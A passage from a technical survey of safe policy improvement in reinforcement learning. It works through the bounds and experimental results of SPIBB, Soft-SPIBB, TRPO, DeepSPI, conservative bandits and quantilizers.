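| B | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions A and D have fewer than 12 visits, so they keep their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The other 0.7 goes to C, the better of the two well-visited actions. The average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. An unconstrained optimiser would always choose D, whose estimated value of 4 is based on ten visits.

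The relaxed variant can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest value down. D gets its reference probability of 0.2, and C, which is well visited, gets the rest. A's probability drops to zero, and the average value rises to 3.2. Dropping A relies on an estimate from only five visits, and the safety theorem does not cover this variant.

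The relaxed variant nevertheless did better than the original in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. A reference policy tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often poor. When the data came from a random policy instead, the original did slightly better.

### The theorem and the visits it requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy from SPIBB falls no more than ζ below the reference, where

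ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ) − [ J(π_new, M̂) − J(π_ref, M̂) ]

Here V is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and M̂ is the estimated model. The first term allows for error in the model. The second subtracts the new policy's gain in the model.

The proof derives the first term by showing that the estimated transition probabilities for a pair are close to the true ones when the pair has been visited enough. Any policy that obeys the copying rule therefore performs nearly the same in the model as in reality. The reference also obeys the rule, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors for the trained policy and the reference.

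Uncertain pairs do not add to this error, because the proof never estimates their transitions separately. It treats each free choice and the copied actions that follow it as one long action. If the reference policy produced the logs, they contain direct evidence of how these long actions turn out.

The error term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. For a fixed V, the number of visits needed grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 requires 25 times as many visits. This is much slower than the exponential growth with importance weights.

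The numbers are still enormous. Laroche and colleagues give a condition, based on the work of Petrik and colleagues, under which the engineers can optimise the estimated model without copying anything. Every state-action pair must have at least this many visits:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)

Their paper's main test problem is a grid with 25 states and four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.1² × 0.05²) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so the condition requires about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs. If a trip takes about 20 moves, collecting these visits would take more than 40 million trips, even with the visits spread evenly. The largest dataset in the grid experiments had 10,000 trips.

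SPIBB does not need this many visits to every pair, but its theorem is no less demanding about the pairs it changes. The first term of the theorem has the following values on the same grid:

| Threshold N | Error term in the bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 1 million | 0.57 |
| 32.8 million | 0.10 |

The last threshold is four times 8.2 million because the error term in the theorem is twice as large as the one used for the simpler condition. The main grid results use thresholds of 5 and 20. The reference earns 0.4 on this grid and no return is negative, so the shortfall cannot exceed 0.4, and a bound of 128 gives no information about how bad the new policy could be. If no estimated gain is counted, the bound falls below 0.4 only at about 2 million visits.

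At practical thresholds, the case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments. The theorem shows why copying should help, but not which threshold to use. Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting that has to be large enough for safety and small enough to allow improvement. They could see which values worked because they could compute each policy's true performance. Engineers who have only logs cannot, so they would need a simulator or a separate test set to check their choice.

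### Results on grids, random environments and a helicopter

In the grid experiment, Laroche and colleagues placed the agent in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five board, with a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The reference policy has a performance of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. The researchers generated random datasets of 10 to 10,000 trips, used every method to train a policy on each dataset, and computed each policy's true performance. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the mean performance over all runs and over the worst 1%.

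Optimising the estimated model without constraints improved on the reference on average, but some runs were catastrophic, even with large datasets. The reference takes some actions so rarely in certain states that they appear only once or twice in thousands of trajectories. If one of these attempts happens to go well, the optimised policy relies on that action. SPIBB avoids this by copying the reference for these state-action pairs.

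With a threshold of 5, the relaxed variant stayed above the reference even in the worst 1% of runs. The original method did slightly worse and fell below the reference on datasets of only ten trips. With a threshold of 20, both methods were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

The other methods had more trouble. A robust method that maximised the worst-case return kept the agent in the middle of the board, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. Another method subtracts a penalty of κ/√n from the reward of a state-action pair with n visits. In theory, κ should be about 100 on this problem, but the best value in the experiments was 0.003. At 0.004 the agent avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect. Even at 0.003, some runs on small datasets were disastrous, although the mean was very good. High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly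 safe, although Laroche and colleagues had set its permitted error probability to 0.9.

Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments with 50 states and four actions, along with reference policies of varying quality. The hardest case was a reference 90% of the way from a uniformly random policy to the optimal one, because a new policy could improve on it only slightly but could do much worse. With a threshold of 10, the relaxed variant had the best mean performance, and the two SPIBB methods were the only ones they considered safe in the worst 1% of runs.

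This judgement allows for some loss. Laroche and colleagues score policies so that the reference gets 0 and the optimum 1, and they still consider −0.5 a good score in this case. A policy with that score is 85% of the way from random to optimal, compared with 90% for the reference. They add that the theorem predicts this loss, but its bound is too loose to do so. With 50 states and a threshold of 10, the error term is about 236 at δ = 0.05, so any loss would satisfy the bound.

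The ranking reversed when the reference policy was only 10% of the way to the optimum. Unconstrained optimisation and the reward penalty did best, both in safety and in average performance. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because it copied a bad policy that almost any change would have improved.

Laroche and colleagues used a simulated helicopter to test whether the idea works with a neural network. The helicopter has nine possible thrusts and receives a higher reward the closer it lands to a target. Its position and speed vary continuously, so exact states almost never repeat and can't usefully be counted. The researchers instead approximated the count for each action by adding up how similar the current state was to each logged state where that action was taken. They then trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network estimates action values, and used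 the approximate counts to decide when to copy the reference.

Each setting was run 300 times on datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 moves. The ordinary DQN was much worse than the reference on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the mean with thresholds of at least 1 and the worst 10% with thresholds of at least 8. When trained repeatedly on the same dataset, the ordinary DQN produced very different policies depending on the random seed, while SPIBB gave stable results with thresholds of at least 4. The theorem does not apply here, because it assumes a finite number of states and true visit counts.

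### A softer rule and a failed proof

SPIBB treats an action with 11 visits and one with 12 completely differently if the threshold is 12. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for change in each state. A policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Suppose e is 0.1 for an action with 100 visits and 0.5 for one with 4 visits, and the budget ε is 0.12. Moving probability between two actions with 100 visits each costs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 per unit, so up to 0.6 can move. Moving it from a well-visited action to the one with 4 visits costs 0.6 per unit, so only 0.2 can move.

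The method, called Soft-SPIBB, outperformed SPIBB in their experiments, both on average and in the worst runs. They also described it as provably safe, but the proof assumes that the expected error at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the error at the current pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the expected error may grow by only about 5% per step.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that an ordinary fork in an agent's path can violate this assumption. Suppose an agent can reach two rooms only through a fork, and it visits the fork 100 times and each room 50 times. Each room has half as many visits as the fork, so its error is √2 times as large, which breaks the assumption for any discount factor above about 0.71. With more branches, the assumption fails at lower discount factors too. In the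 random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no reference policy and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every pair when the discount factor was above 0.6.

This removes the guarantee but does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies. To restore the guarantee, Scholl and colleagues used another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, which does not need the assumption. The theorem requires the new policy's actions in every state to be at least as good on average as the reference's, judged by their values under the reference policy. The original algorithms satisfy this condition if they stop after one round of optimisation, but not necessarily if they continue. The repaired algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, enforces the condition in every round.

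Scholl and colleagues also corrected the theorem. Its original proof applied a concentration inequality for averages of independent samples to values computed from the estimated model, which are not such averages. Their version instead averages the returns that followed each logged visit and assumes that these returns are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is then at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible absolute return.

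The repaired guarantee is also very strict. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 on the 25-state grid requires ε = 0.005. With δ = 0.05, an action with 100 visits has an error of about 0.41, so a policy can move only 0.6 percentage points of probability between two such actions. Switching completely from one action to another requires about 2.7 million visits to each.

In their performance tests on random environments, Scholl and colleagues used ε = 2 and δ = 1. With a maximum return of 1, these settings give a bound of 40 that holds with a probability of at least zero, which guarantees nothing. They conclude from separate tests of the bounds that useful guarantees need huge amounts of data. The SPIBB variant that performed best in their tests counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget, and it has no proven guarantee. Relaxing the rule of the original SPIBB also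 improved the results but left the method without a proof.

### Getting more from the same data

Part of the problem is that the SPIBB theorem allows for any action leading to any state. On the 25-state grid, this accounts for 17.3 of the logarithm's value of 25.6, although a move there has at most four outcomes. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes most of this excess by replacing each random outcome with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent lands in the first cell and, if not, whether it lands in the second. Every step then has only two outcomes, and the logarithm becomes ln(8·S²·A²/δ). The questions appear only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change.

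For ζ = 0.1 on the grid, this reduces the required threshold from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. The reduction grows with the number of states, because the old threshold rises roughly in proportion to that number and the new one only logarithmically. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, the formulas give about 100 million for the old threshold and 21 million for the new one. A second bound, which calculates the uncertainty of each yes-or-no question more precisely, is even lower. But Wienhöft and colleagues report that even their improved bounds need more than 10 million visits per pair at this size, which they call infeasible.

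They therefore tested the bounds indirectly. They chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the ζ it implied, and used the lower thresholds that their own bounds gave for the same ζ. They ran each experiment 1,000 times on three problems: the grid, a boat that earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall without going over, and a resource-gathering task with 376 states. On the grid, SPIBB with their second bound needed about half as much data to start improving on the reference.

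The experiment usefully shows that lower thresholds worked well on these three problems, but it does not confirm the guarantee. At δ = 0.05, their first bound lowers the threshold on the grid from 20 to about 11, and both thresholds give the same uninformative bound of 128.

Engineers can achieve a larger reduction in the data required when they know something about the structure of the environment. Engelen and colleagues use known relationships between transition probabilities, so that data about one action also improve the estimates for others. On the grid, for example, the chances of slipping sideways or backwards are the same everywhere. Engineers who know this need to estimate only one distribution with four outcomes, instead of 100 distributions with up to 25 outcomes each. The condition for optimising without copying then requires about 2 million moves in total, compared with 820 million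 before.

Petrik and colleagues had applied a similar idea to a problem of storing energy in a battery and selling it later. They knew the physics of the battery, so although the problem had 1,000 state-action pairs, they had to estimate only how prices moved between ten levels. Both approaches reduce the data needed only if the assumed structure is correct. If one corner of the grid is more slippery than the rest, pooling the data will hide the difference.

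### What the reference policy has to provide

SPIBB needs the reference's action probabilities in every state where it might fall back on them. If a hospital estimates these probabilities from its doctors' past choices, as in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, the estimates are poor in rarely visited states, which is where SPIBB relies on them most. For example, if doctors choose a treatment 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that it does not appear in five visits to a state, in which case the copied policy would never use it there.

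The theorem also assumes that the reference policy produced the data. Laroche and colleagues tested what happens without this assumption by collecting the grid data with a uniformly random policy, while SPIBB still copied the same reference. SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, but it was no longer completely safe when data were very scarce (20 or fewer trips) and the threshold was 10 or less.

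A policy that copies the reference also copies its faults, such as bumping into people. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine safe policy improvement with a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead to states the engineers have marked as unsafe.

A shield based on logged data must also account for estimation error. Suppose the engineers accept a collision probability of at most 5% for an action and want 95% confidence. After 20 attempts without a collision, the true probability could still be as high as 14%, so the shield has to block the action until the log contains 59 attempts without a collision. This can conflict with SPIBB, which would keep a rarely tried action at its reference probability. If the shield blocks that action, its probability has to move to another action, and the original SPIBB theorem no longer applies because the new policy doesn't copy the reference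 exactly for the blocked action.

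## Holding performance up while the agent learns live

Unlike an agent that trains on logs, one that learns live loses reward as soon as it tries a bad policy. There are two main ways to limit this loss. One is to keep every update so small that the new policy can't be much worse than the previous one. The other is to let the agent explore only as much as it can offset with the surplus reward it has built up by following the reference policy.

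### Where the gap between two policies comes from

Limits on the size of an update rest on an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the reference policy. The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once and then following the reference, compared with following the reference straight away:

A(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the next state. Now run the new policy from the start and add up the discounted advantages of its actions:

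Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ) = Σₜ γᵗrₜ − V(s₀)

Every value except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. On the right, the expectation of the sum is the new policy's performance, and the expectation of V(s₀) is the reference's. This gives the lemma:

J(π_new) − J(π_ref) = E_new[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The performance gap is the average advantage over the states and actions that the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ.

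Suppose the door on the robot's shortcut is open, and the reference policy would send the robot from anywhere on the shortcut back to the depot to use the corridor.

| Move on the shortcut | Value before the move | Advantage | Discounted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the depot | 5.90 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| Walk up to the door | 5.31 | −1.01 | −0.91 |
| Go through to the office | 4.78 | 5.22 | 4.23 |

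The last column adds up to 2.20, which is the difference between the shortcut's 8.10 and the corridor's 5.90.

A live learner can't use the lemma directly, because it has data only from the policy it has been running. The usual approximation, written L(π_new), averages the new policy's advantages over the states that the old policy visits. In the example, the two policies differ at only one of those states, the depot, so the approximation predicts a loss of 1.12 instead of a gain of 2.20. If the door had opened onto a flight of stairs, the approximation would not have accounted for the fall either.

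### How small an update has to be

The approximation is good when the two policies rarely disagree. Kakade and Langford used this fact in 2002 in a method called conservative policy iteration, which mixes a little of a promising policy π′ into the old one:

π_new = (1 − α)π_old + απ′

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give a simplified version of their bound:

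J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute expected advantage of π′ in any state. The deduction contains α² because L already accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one. An error can arise only after at least two departures, and the chance of two is proportional to α² when α is small.

The predicted gain is proportional to α and the deduction to α², so a small enough α guarantees an improvement whenever π′ has a positive average advantage. For example, if this average is 0.1, ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, the predicted gain is 10α and the deduction is 19,800α². The best choice of α is about 0.00025, which guarantees a gain of about 0.0013. Above about 0.0005, the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

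Schulman and colleagues extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies. In their version, α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The deduction becomes 4εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action, again ignoring its sign. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a 1% change in the policy, it is

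4 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.01² / 0.01² = 3.96

No 1% update can gain enough to offset this deduction. In any state, it can at most move 1% of the probability from an action with an advantage of −1 to one with an advantage of +1, a gain of 0.02. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, the predicted gain is at most 2. At this discount factor, the bound can therefore never guarantee an improvement from an update larger than about 0.5%, however good the new policy looks. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the bound with a 2 in place of the 4, which would halve the deduction but leave it nearly as large as the greatest possible gain.

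### Dropping the constant

Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from their theory would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the theory in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, applies this limit to the average over states instead of the worst state, and ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

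The limit was 0.01 in all the experiments. In the version of the bound that uses this divergence, the penalty coefficient for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 is 39,600, so the penalty for an update that reaches the limit is at least 396. The largest possible gain is below 20, so the bound is useless as a guarantee for such an update.

The case for TRPO is therefore empirical. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while an otherwise identical method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. On a pole-balancing task, learning was somewhat slower when the worst state's divergence was limited instead of the average. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tends to improve steadily. But the robots started from scratch, so the experiments provide little evidence about the risk to a working system.

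Later work restored part of the theory. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves a bound based on the average divergence and uses it to limit the worst-case loss at each TRPO update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also derives a worst-case loss that depends on the size of the allowed step. Neither result restores the guarantee that performance never falls. This matters over a long run because the reference is always the previous policy. With the full penalty, exact advantages and no estimation error, every policy is at least as good as the one before it, and therefore as good as the original. Without that guarantee, each of a hundred updates could lower performance slightly, and the algorithm would not compare the result with the original policy.

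The bound still motivates recent work. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, starts from the bound and then replaces the penalty with a limit on divergence, as TRPO does.

### Deep SPI and errors in a world model

Agents that learn a world model, a program that predicts the next state and reward, also risk learning a policy from the model's errors. In an example from *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative. The current policy almost never goes there, so the mistake hardly affects the model's average error. But a new policy trained inside the model goes straight to that region because of the predicted reward.

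Their update rule picks the policy with the highest average advantage among those close to the current one. A policy counts as close if, in every state, each action's probability is between 2 − C and C times its current probability, for a constant C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, an action with a probability of 0.4 can move to anywhere between 0.36 and 0.44. Repeated updates never lower performance and eventually reach the optimum if there are finitely many states and actions, the advantages are exact, and the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

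A second theorem covers training inside the model. The real gain from an update is at least the gain in the model minus

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

T is the average episode length under the current policy. L_R and L_P are the average errors in the model's predictions of rewards and next states, measured on that policy's data. K limits how sharply values can change between similar states in the model, and D is the largest ratio between an action's new and old probabilities.

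At each step, the new policy can be up to D times as likely as the old one to take an action for which the model is wrong. This factor compounds over time, while discounting multiplies errors by γ at each step, so the total error stays finite only if D is below 1/γ.

The result links model error to shortfall, but it is informative only if the model is very accurate. Suppose γ is 0.99, D is 1.005, episodes last 100 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the model predicts next states perfectly and rewards with an average error of 0.01, ζ is about 302, which is more than the maximum possible return of 100. Reducing ζ to 1 requires an average reward error of about 0.00003.

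The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, a popular successor to TRPO. PPO removes the incentive to push probability ratios past a limit but does not strictly enforce the limit. DeepSPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage, so the same mechanism also restrains changes to the agent's internal representation of states.

Delgrange and colleagues first tested DeepSPI in a small maze, where chance sends the agent into an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one 20% of the time. Moving up at the end brings a large bonus in the upper corridor and a heavy loss in the lower one, while moving right is safe in both. PPO's representation merged the two end cells, so PPO learned to always move right and got a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished the cells and reached about 8. PPO did not settle on moving up in both corridors, which would have returned −1.1, so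 the maze shows DeepSPI finding an improvement that PPO missed, but not preventing a shortfall.

On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO that used the same prediction errors without restraining their effect. A run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO. The guarantee does not cover these experiments, because they used γ = 0.99 and a ratio limit of 1.1, while the theorem requires ratios below about 1.01. A variant that trained its policy entirely inside the world model, the case for which the theorem matters most, learned sensible behaviour in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

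### A budget for exploration

Small updates are unnecessary if the agent can afford an occasional bad choice. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but can never afford to be more than 10% below the revenue its current page would have earned. In the bandit version of this problem, one action is the default. After every step t, the agent must satisfy

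(expected reward of all choices so far) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀

where μ₀ is the default's expected reward. In this formula, α is the fraction of the default's reward that the agent may give up.

Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so that the agent has to average at least 0.45. After 100 default steps, it has earned 50 and needed only 45, which leaves a surplus of 5. A step that earns nothing reduces the surplus by 0.45, so the agent can take 11 exploratory steps even if they all earn nothing. The total is then 50 after 111 steps, just above the required 49.95. The agent needs eight more default steps before it can risk another exploratory step. If the new action earns 0.4 instead, each trial reduces the surplus by only 0.05, and the same surplus of 5 allows 100 trials.

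The agent doesn't know in advance what a new action earns. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, handles this with confidence intervals:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the expected reward of each action.
2. Propose the action with the highest upper limit.
3. Add up the lower limits for all past choices and the proposed one, and subtract the required total.
4. Take the proposed action if the result is zero or more. Otherwise take the default.

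The lower limit on an untried action's reward is zero, so the agent assumes the action will yield nothing. As data come in and the limit rises, the algorithm also revalues past trials of that action, which makes more of the surplus available for exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds at every step of the run.

Meeting the constraint slows learning. Researchers measure this by regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with taking the best action from the start. The simplest safe approach is to play the default until the surplus covers everything an ordinary learner might lose, then switch to that learner. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order KL/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives and L grows only logarithmically with time. Ordinary regret can grow with the square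 root of time, so the added term matters less over time. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid added regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if it has to meet the constraint only at the end.

In simulations, the default action was worth 0.5, one other action was worth 0.6 and three were worth 0.4. Results were averaged over about 4,000 runs for each setting. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm. An algorithm that had to meet the constraint only at the end had lower regret, but it broke the constraint early on.

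The regret theorem's bound is much too loose for this problem. Over 10,000 steps with δ = 1/10,000, its added term is about 5,400, while an agent that never explored would lose only 1,000. The safety guarantee does not depend on this term, so the loose bound does not weaken it.

### When exploration changes the state

A bandit agent can return to the default and immediately start rebuilding its surplus, but an agent in a Markov decision process may first have to recover from the state exploration left it in. For example, a robot that has run down its battery on an untried route earns no reward for a while, even under the reference policy. Garcelon and colleagues therefore had to decide what the budget should measure.

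Garcelon and colleagues require the expected reward of the actual sequence of policies the agent has chosen, computed from the starting state, to stay above (1 − α) times what the reference would have earned over the same period. If each trip starts afresh from the depot, this condition reduces to the bandit one, with whole policies in place of single actions. Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards would be simpler, but these averages can be far from what the robot earns in its first weeks. Averaging over everything the learning algorithm might have done would be more accurate, but the agent observes only one run of itself, and if it simulated others in an estimated model, the error would grow with time.

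The CUCRL2 algorithm builds a model of the environment from all the data so far and finds the policy that would be best if every uncertain quantity turned out favourably. It then evaluates the same policy pessimistically. If the pessimistic result fits within the budget, the agent runs the policy for a while. Otherwise it runs the reference, and the data it collects then also improve the model.

The analysis assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible events such as breaking a vase or falling down the stairs. The budget therefore limits only losses from which the agent can recover, and an engineer worried about permanent damage needs some other protection.

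### Switching only when the bounds separate

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents SEA, an algorithm that allows no exploratory losses in one-step decisions that depend on a context, such as ranking documents for a search query. SEA runs the reference policy, trains a new policy on the resulting log and computes confidence bounds for both, using importance weights and the same kind of concentration inequality as High Confidence Policy Improvement. When the new policy's lower bound reaches the reference policy's upper bound, SEA deploys the new policy, which then collects data for the next candidate.

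If both bounds hold, the new policy can't be worse than the one it replaces. Each bound can fail with probability δ, so Jagerman and colleagues conclude that at any given time SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% for δ = 0.05. That guarantee doesn't cover a whole run with many possible switches. The proof also has a gap, because SEA doesn't keep a separate test set. SEA made no bad deployments in the experiments, but that result doesn't follow from the proof.

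Jagerman and colleagues simulated up to 10 million search queries and measured the quality of each ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Users in the "perfect" click setting never clicked on irrelevant documents. In the "near-random" setting, they clicked on 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and 60% of the most relevant ones. The table gives the total quality gained or lost relative to the reference. The online ranker learns without any safety constraint, and the last column shows results for a version of SEA that compares plain estimates instead of confidence bounds.

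| Dataset and clicks | Online ranker | SEA | SEA without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istella-s, near-random | −138,289 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR10k, near-random | +849,714 | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| MSLR10k, perfect | +1,180,033 | +996,332 | +1,125,342 |

With near-random clicks, SEA never deployed a new policy on either dataset. It therefore avoided a large loss on Istella-s but missed a large gain on MSLR10k. With perfect clicks, it obtained most of the available gain. The version without bounds was never worse than the reference in the experiments and often outperformed SEA, so the bounds seem stricter than these problems required.

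A 10% allowance for shortfall would have affected the two noisy cases differently. On MSLR10k, the online ranker's largest recorded deficit was 24 after 10,000 queries, less than 1% of what the reference would have scored, so it would have stayed within the allowance. On Istella-s, the ranker was about 13% behind after 1,000 queries, so the allowance would have forced it back to the reference early on. Another online method on Istella-s was 10,421 behind after a million queries but 3,838 ahead after 10 million. A constraint on the final total would miss a long deficit like this.

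### Stricter budgets and the need for a fallback

Some recent methods allow less slack than a fixed percentage of total reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the constraint to each step separately. With a reference reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, every action must have an expected reward of at least 0.45, even after 100 steps of following the reference. The agent can still learn because rewards in this setting are a linear function of an action's features, so it can learn about large departures from the reference by trying small ones.

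*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* lets the cumulative expected loss relative to the baseline grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. A 10% allowance on a reward of 0.5 per step would permit a total loss of 50,000 after a million steps and 100,000 after two million, whereas a logarithmic limit barely increases over the second million.

An algorithm can even constrain the rewards the agent actually receives if the default's reward is known and constant, as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes. The agent then builds a certain surplus each time it chooses the default. If rewards can't be negative, and the agent explores only when its surplus can cover a reward of zero, bad luck can't make it break the constraint. An ordinary reference policy's rewards vary, so the surplus from following it isn't certain.

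Budget methods generally assume that the agent can use the reference policy at any time. They also need to know the reference's expected reward, though the agent can learn this along the way. When it has to, Conservative UCB uses the upper end of its estimate to calculate how much reward the constraint requires, and the constant in the regret added by the constraint rises only from 6 to 7. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also covers both known and unknown reference rewards, and argues that a company often has a good estimate of how its existing strategy performs.

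The assumption that the baseline is always available is harder to relax. A hospital can't always switch a patient back to the standard protocol halfway through a new treatment, and the protocol may not cover a patient in that condition. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a bandit agent that can never play the baseline or observe its rewards. The agent has a fixed allowance for its total loss relative to the baseline's average reward, and must identify the best action before it runs out of allowance or trials. If the baseline averages 0.5 per trial and the allowance is 5, ten trials that earn nothing use it up. Because the agent has no safe action to fall back on, it can make up its losses only by finding an action that earns more than the baseline.

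## Capping how much likelier than the reference any action may become

DeepSPI limits how far an action's probability can move in one update, which keeps errors in its world model under control. Applying a similar limit relative to a fixed reference policy also protects against costs that nobody has measured or even thought of. Suppose that no action is more than k times as likely under the new policy π as under the reference, and let c(a) be the expected cost of action a. If no cost is negative, then

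E_π[c] = Σₐ π(a) · c(a)

≤ Σₐ k · π_ref(a) · c(a) = k · E_ref[c]

The new policy's expected cost is therefore at most k times the reference's. The engineers don't need to know c. They only need to be confident that the reference's expected cost would still be acceptable if it were k times as large. (The number k is also the largest possible importance weight.)

For example, suppose the door is always open and the robot's reference policy takes the shortcut on 5% of trips, breaking a vase each time. A broken vase lowers the true return by 4.5, so the reference loses 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225 per trip on average. With k = 2, a new policy can take the shortcut on at most 10% of trips, so it loses at most 0.45 on average. A policy that maximised the delivery reward would always take the shortcut and lose 4.5 per trip.

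The argument also bounds the shortfall. If the true return is the proxy return minus the unknown cost, and the new policy gains G in proxy return, its shortfall is at most (k − 1) · E_ref[c] − G. Taking the shortcut on 10% of trips instead of 5% raises the delivery reward by about 0.11, so the shortfall is at most 0.225 − 0.11 = 0.115. The robot's shortfall equals this bound because all of the cost comes from the shortcut.

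The cap must hold for every action, unlike a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this argument to design the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best fraction q of a reference policy's actions. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the reference might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under the reference add up to q. It then multiplies these probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to one, which makes k equal to 1/q. If q is 0.1 and the reference's expected cost is 0.02, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.2.

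| Action | Expected reward | Reference policy | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| D | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

Action D takes up half of the best tenth, and C fills the rest. The expected reward rises from 2.8 to 8, compared with 10 for an agent that always chooses D. If D is the only harmful action and has a cost of 0.4, the expected cost rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the most the bound allows.

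Always choosing the highest-reward action can have a far higher expected cost than quantilizing. Suppose D is harmless, but a fifth action has a reward of 11 and a cost of 200, and the reference takes it once in 10,000 decisions. The reference's expected cost is again 0.02. A maximiser takes the fifth action every time, so its expected cost is 200, whereas the quantilizer takes it once in 1,000 decisions, so its expected cost is 0.2.

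A simple way to build a quantilizer is to draw many actions from the reference, rank them and pick one at random from the top tenth. Drawing only ten actions and taking the best also keeps the ratio at or below 10, because the agent can't choose an action that isn't among the ten. But with many possible actions, the best of ten averages about the 91st percentile of the reference's actions, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages the 95th.

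Taylor proved that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected reward than a quantilizer. If a policy makes some action more than k times as likely as the reference does, all of the reference's cost could come from that action, and the policy would then exceed the limit, so any policy with the guarantee must obey the cap. A policy maximizes expected reward under the cap by giving the best action k times its reference probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/k.

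The theorem doesn't say which q to use. If the reference has an expected cost C, a quantilizer's true return is at least its expected reward minus C/q. For the four actions in the table, this gives the following guaranteed returns:

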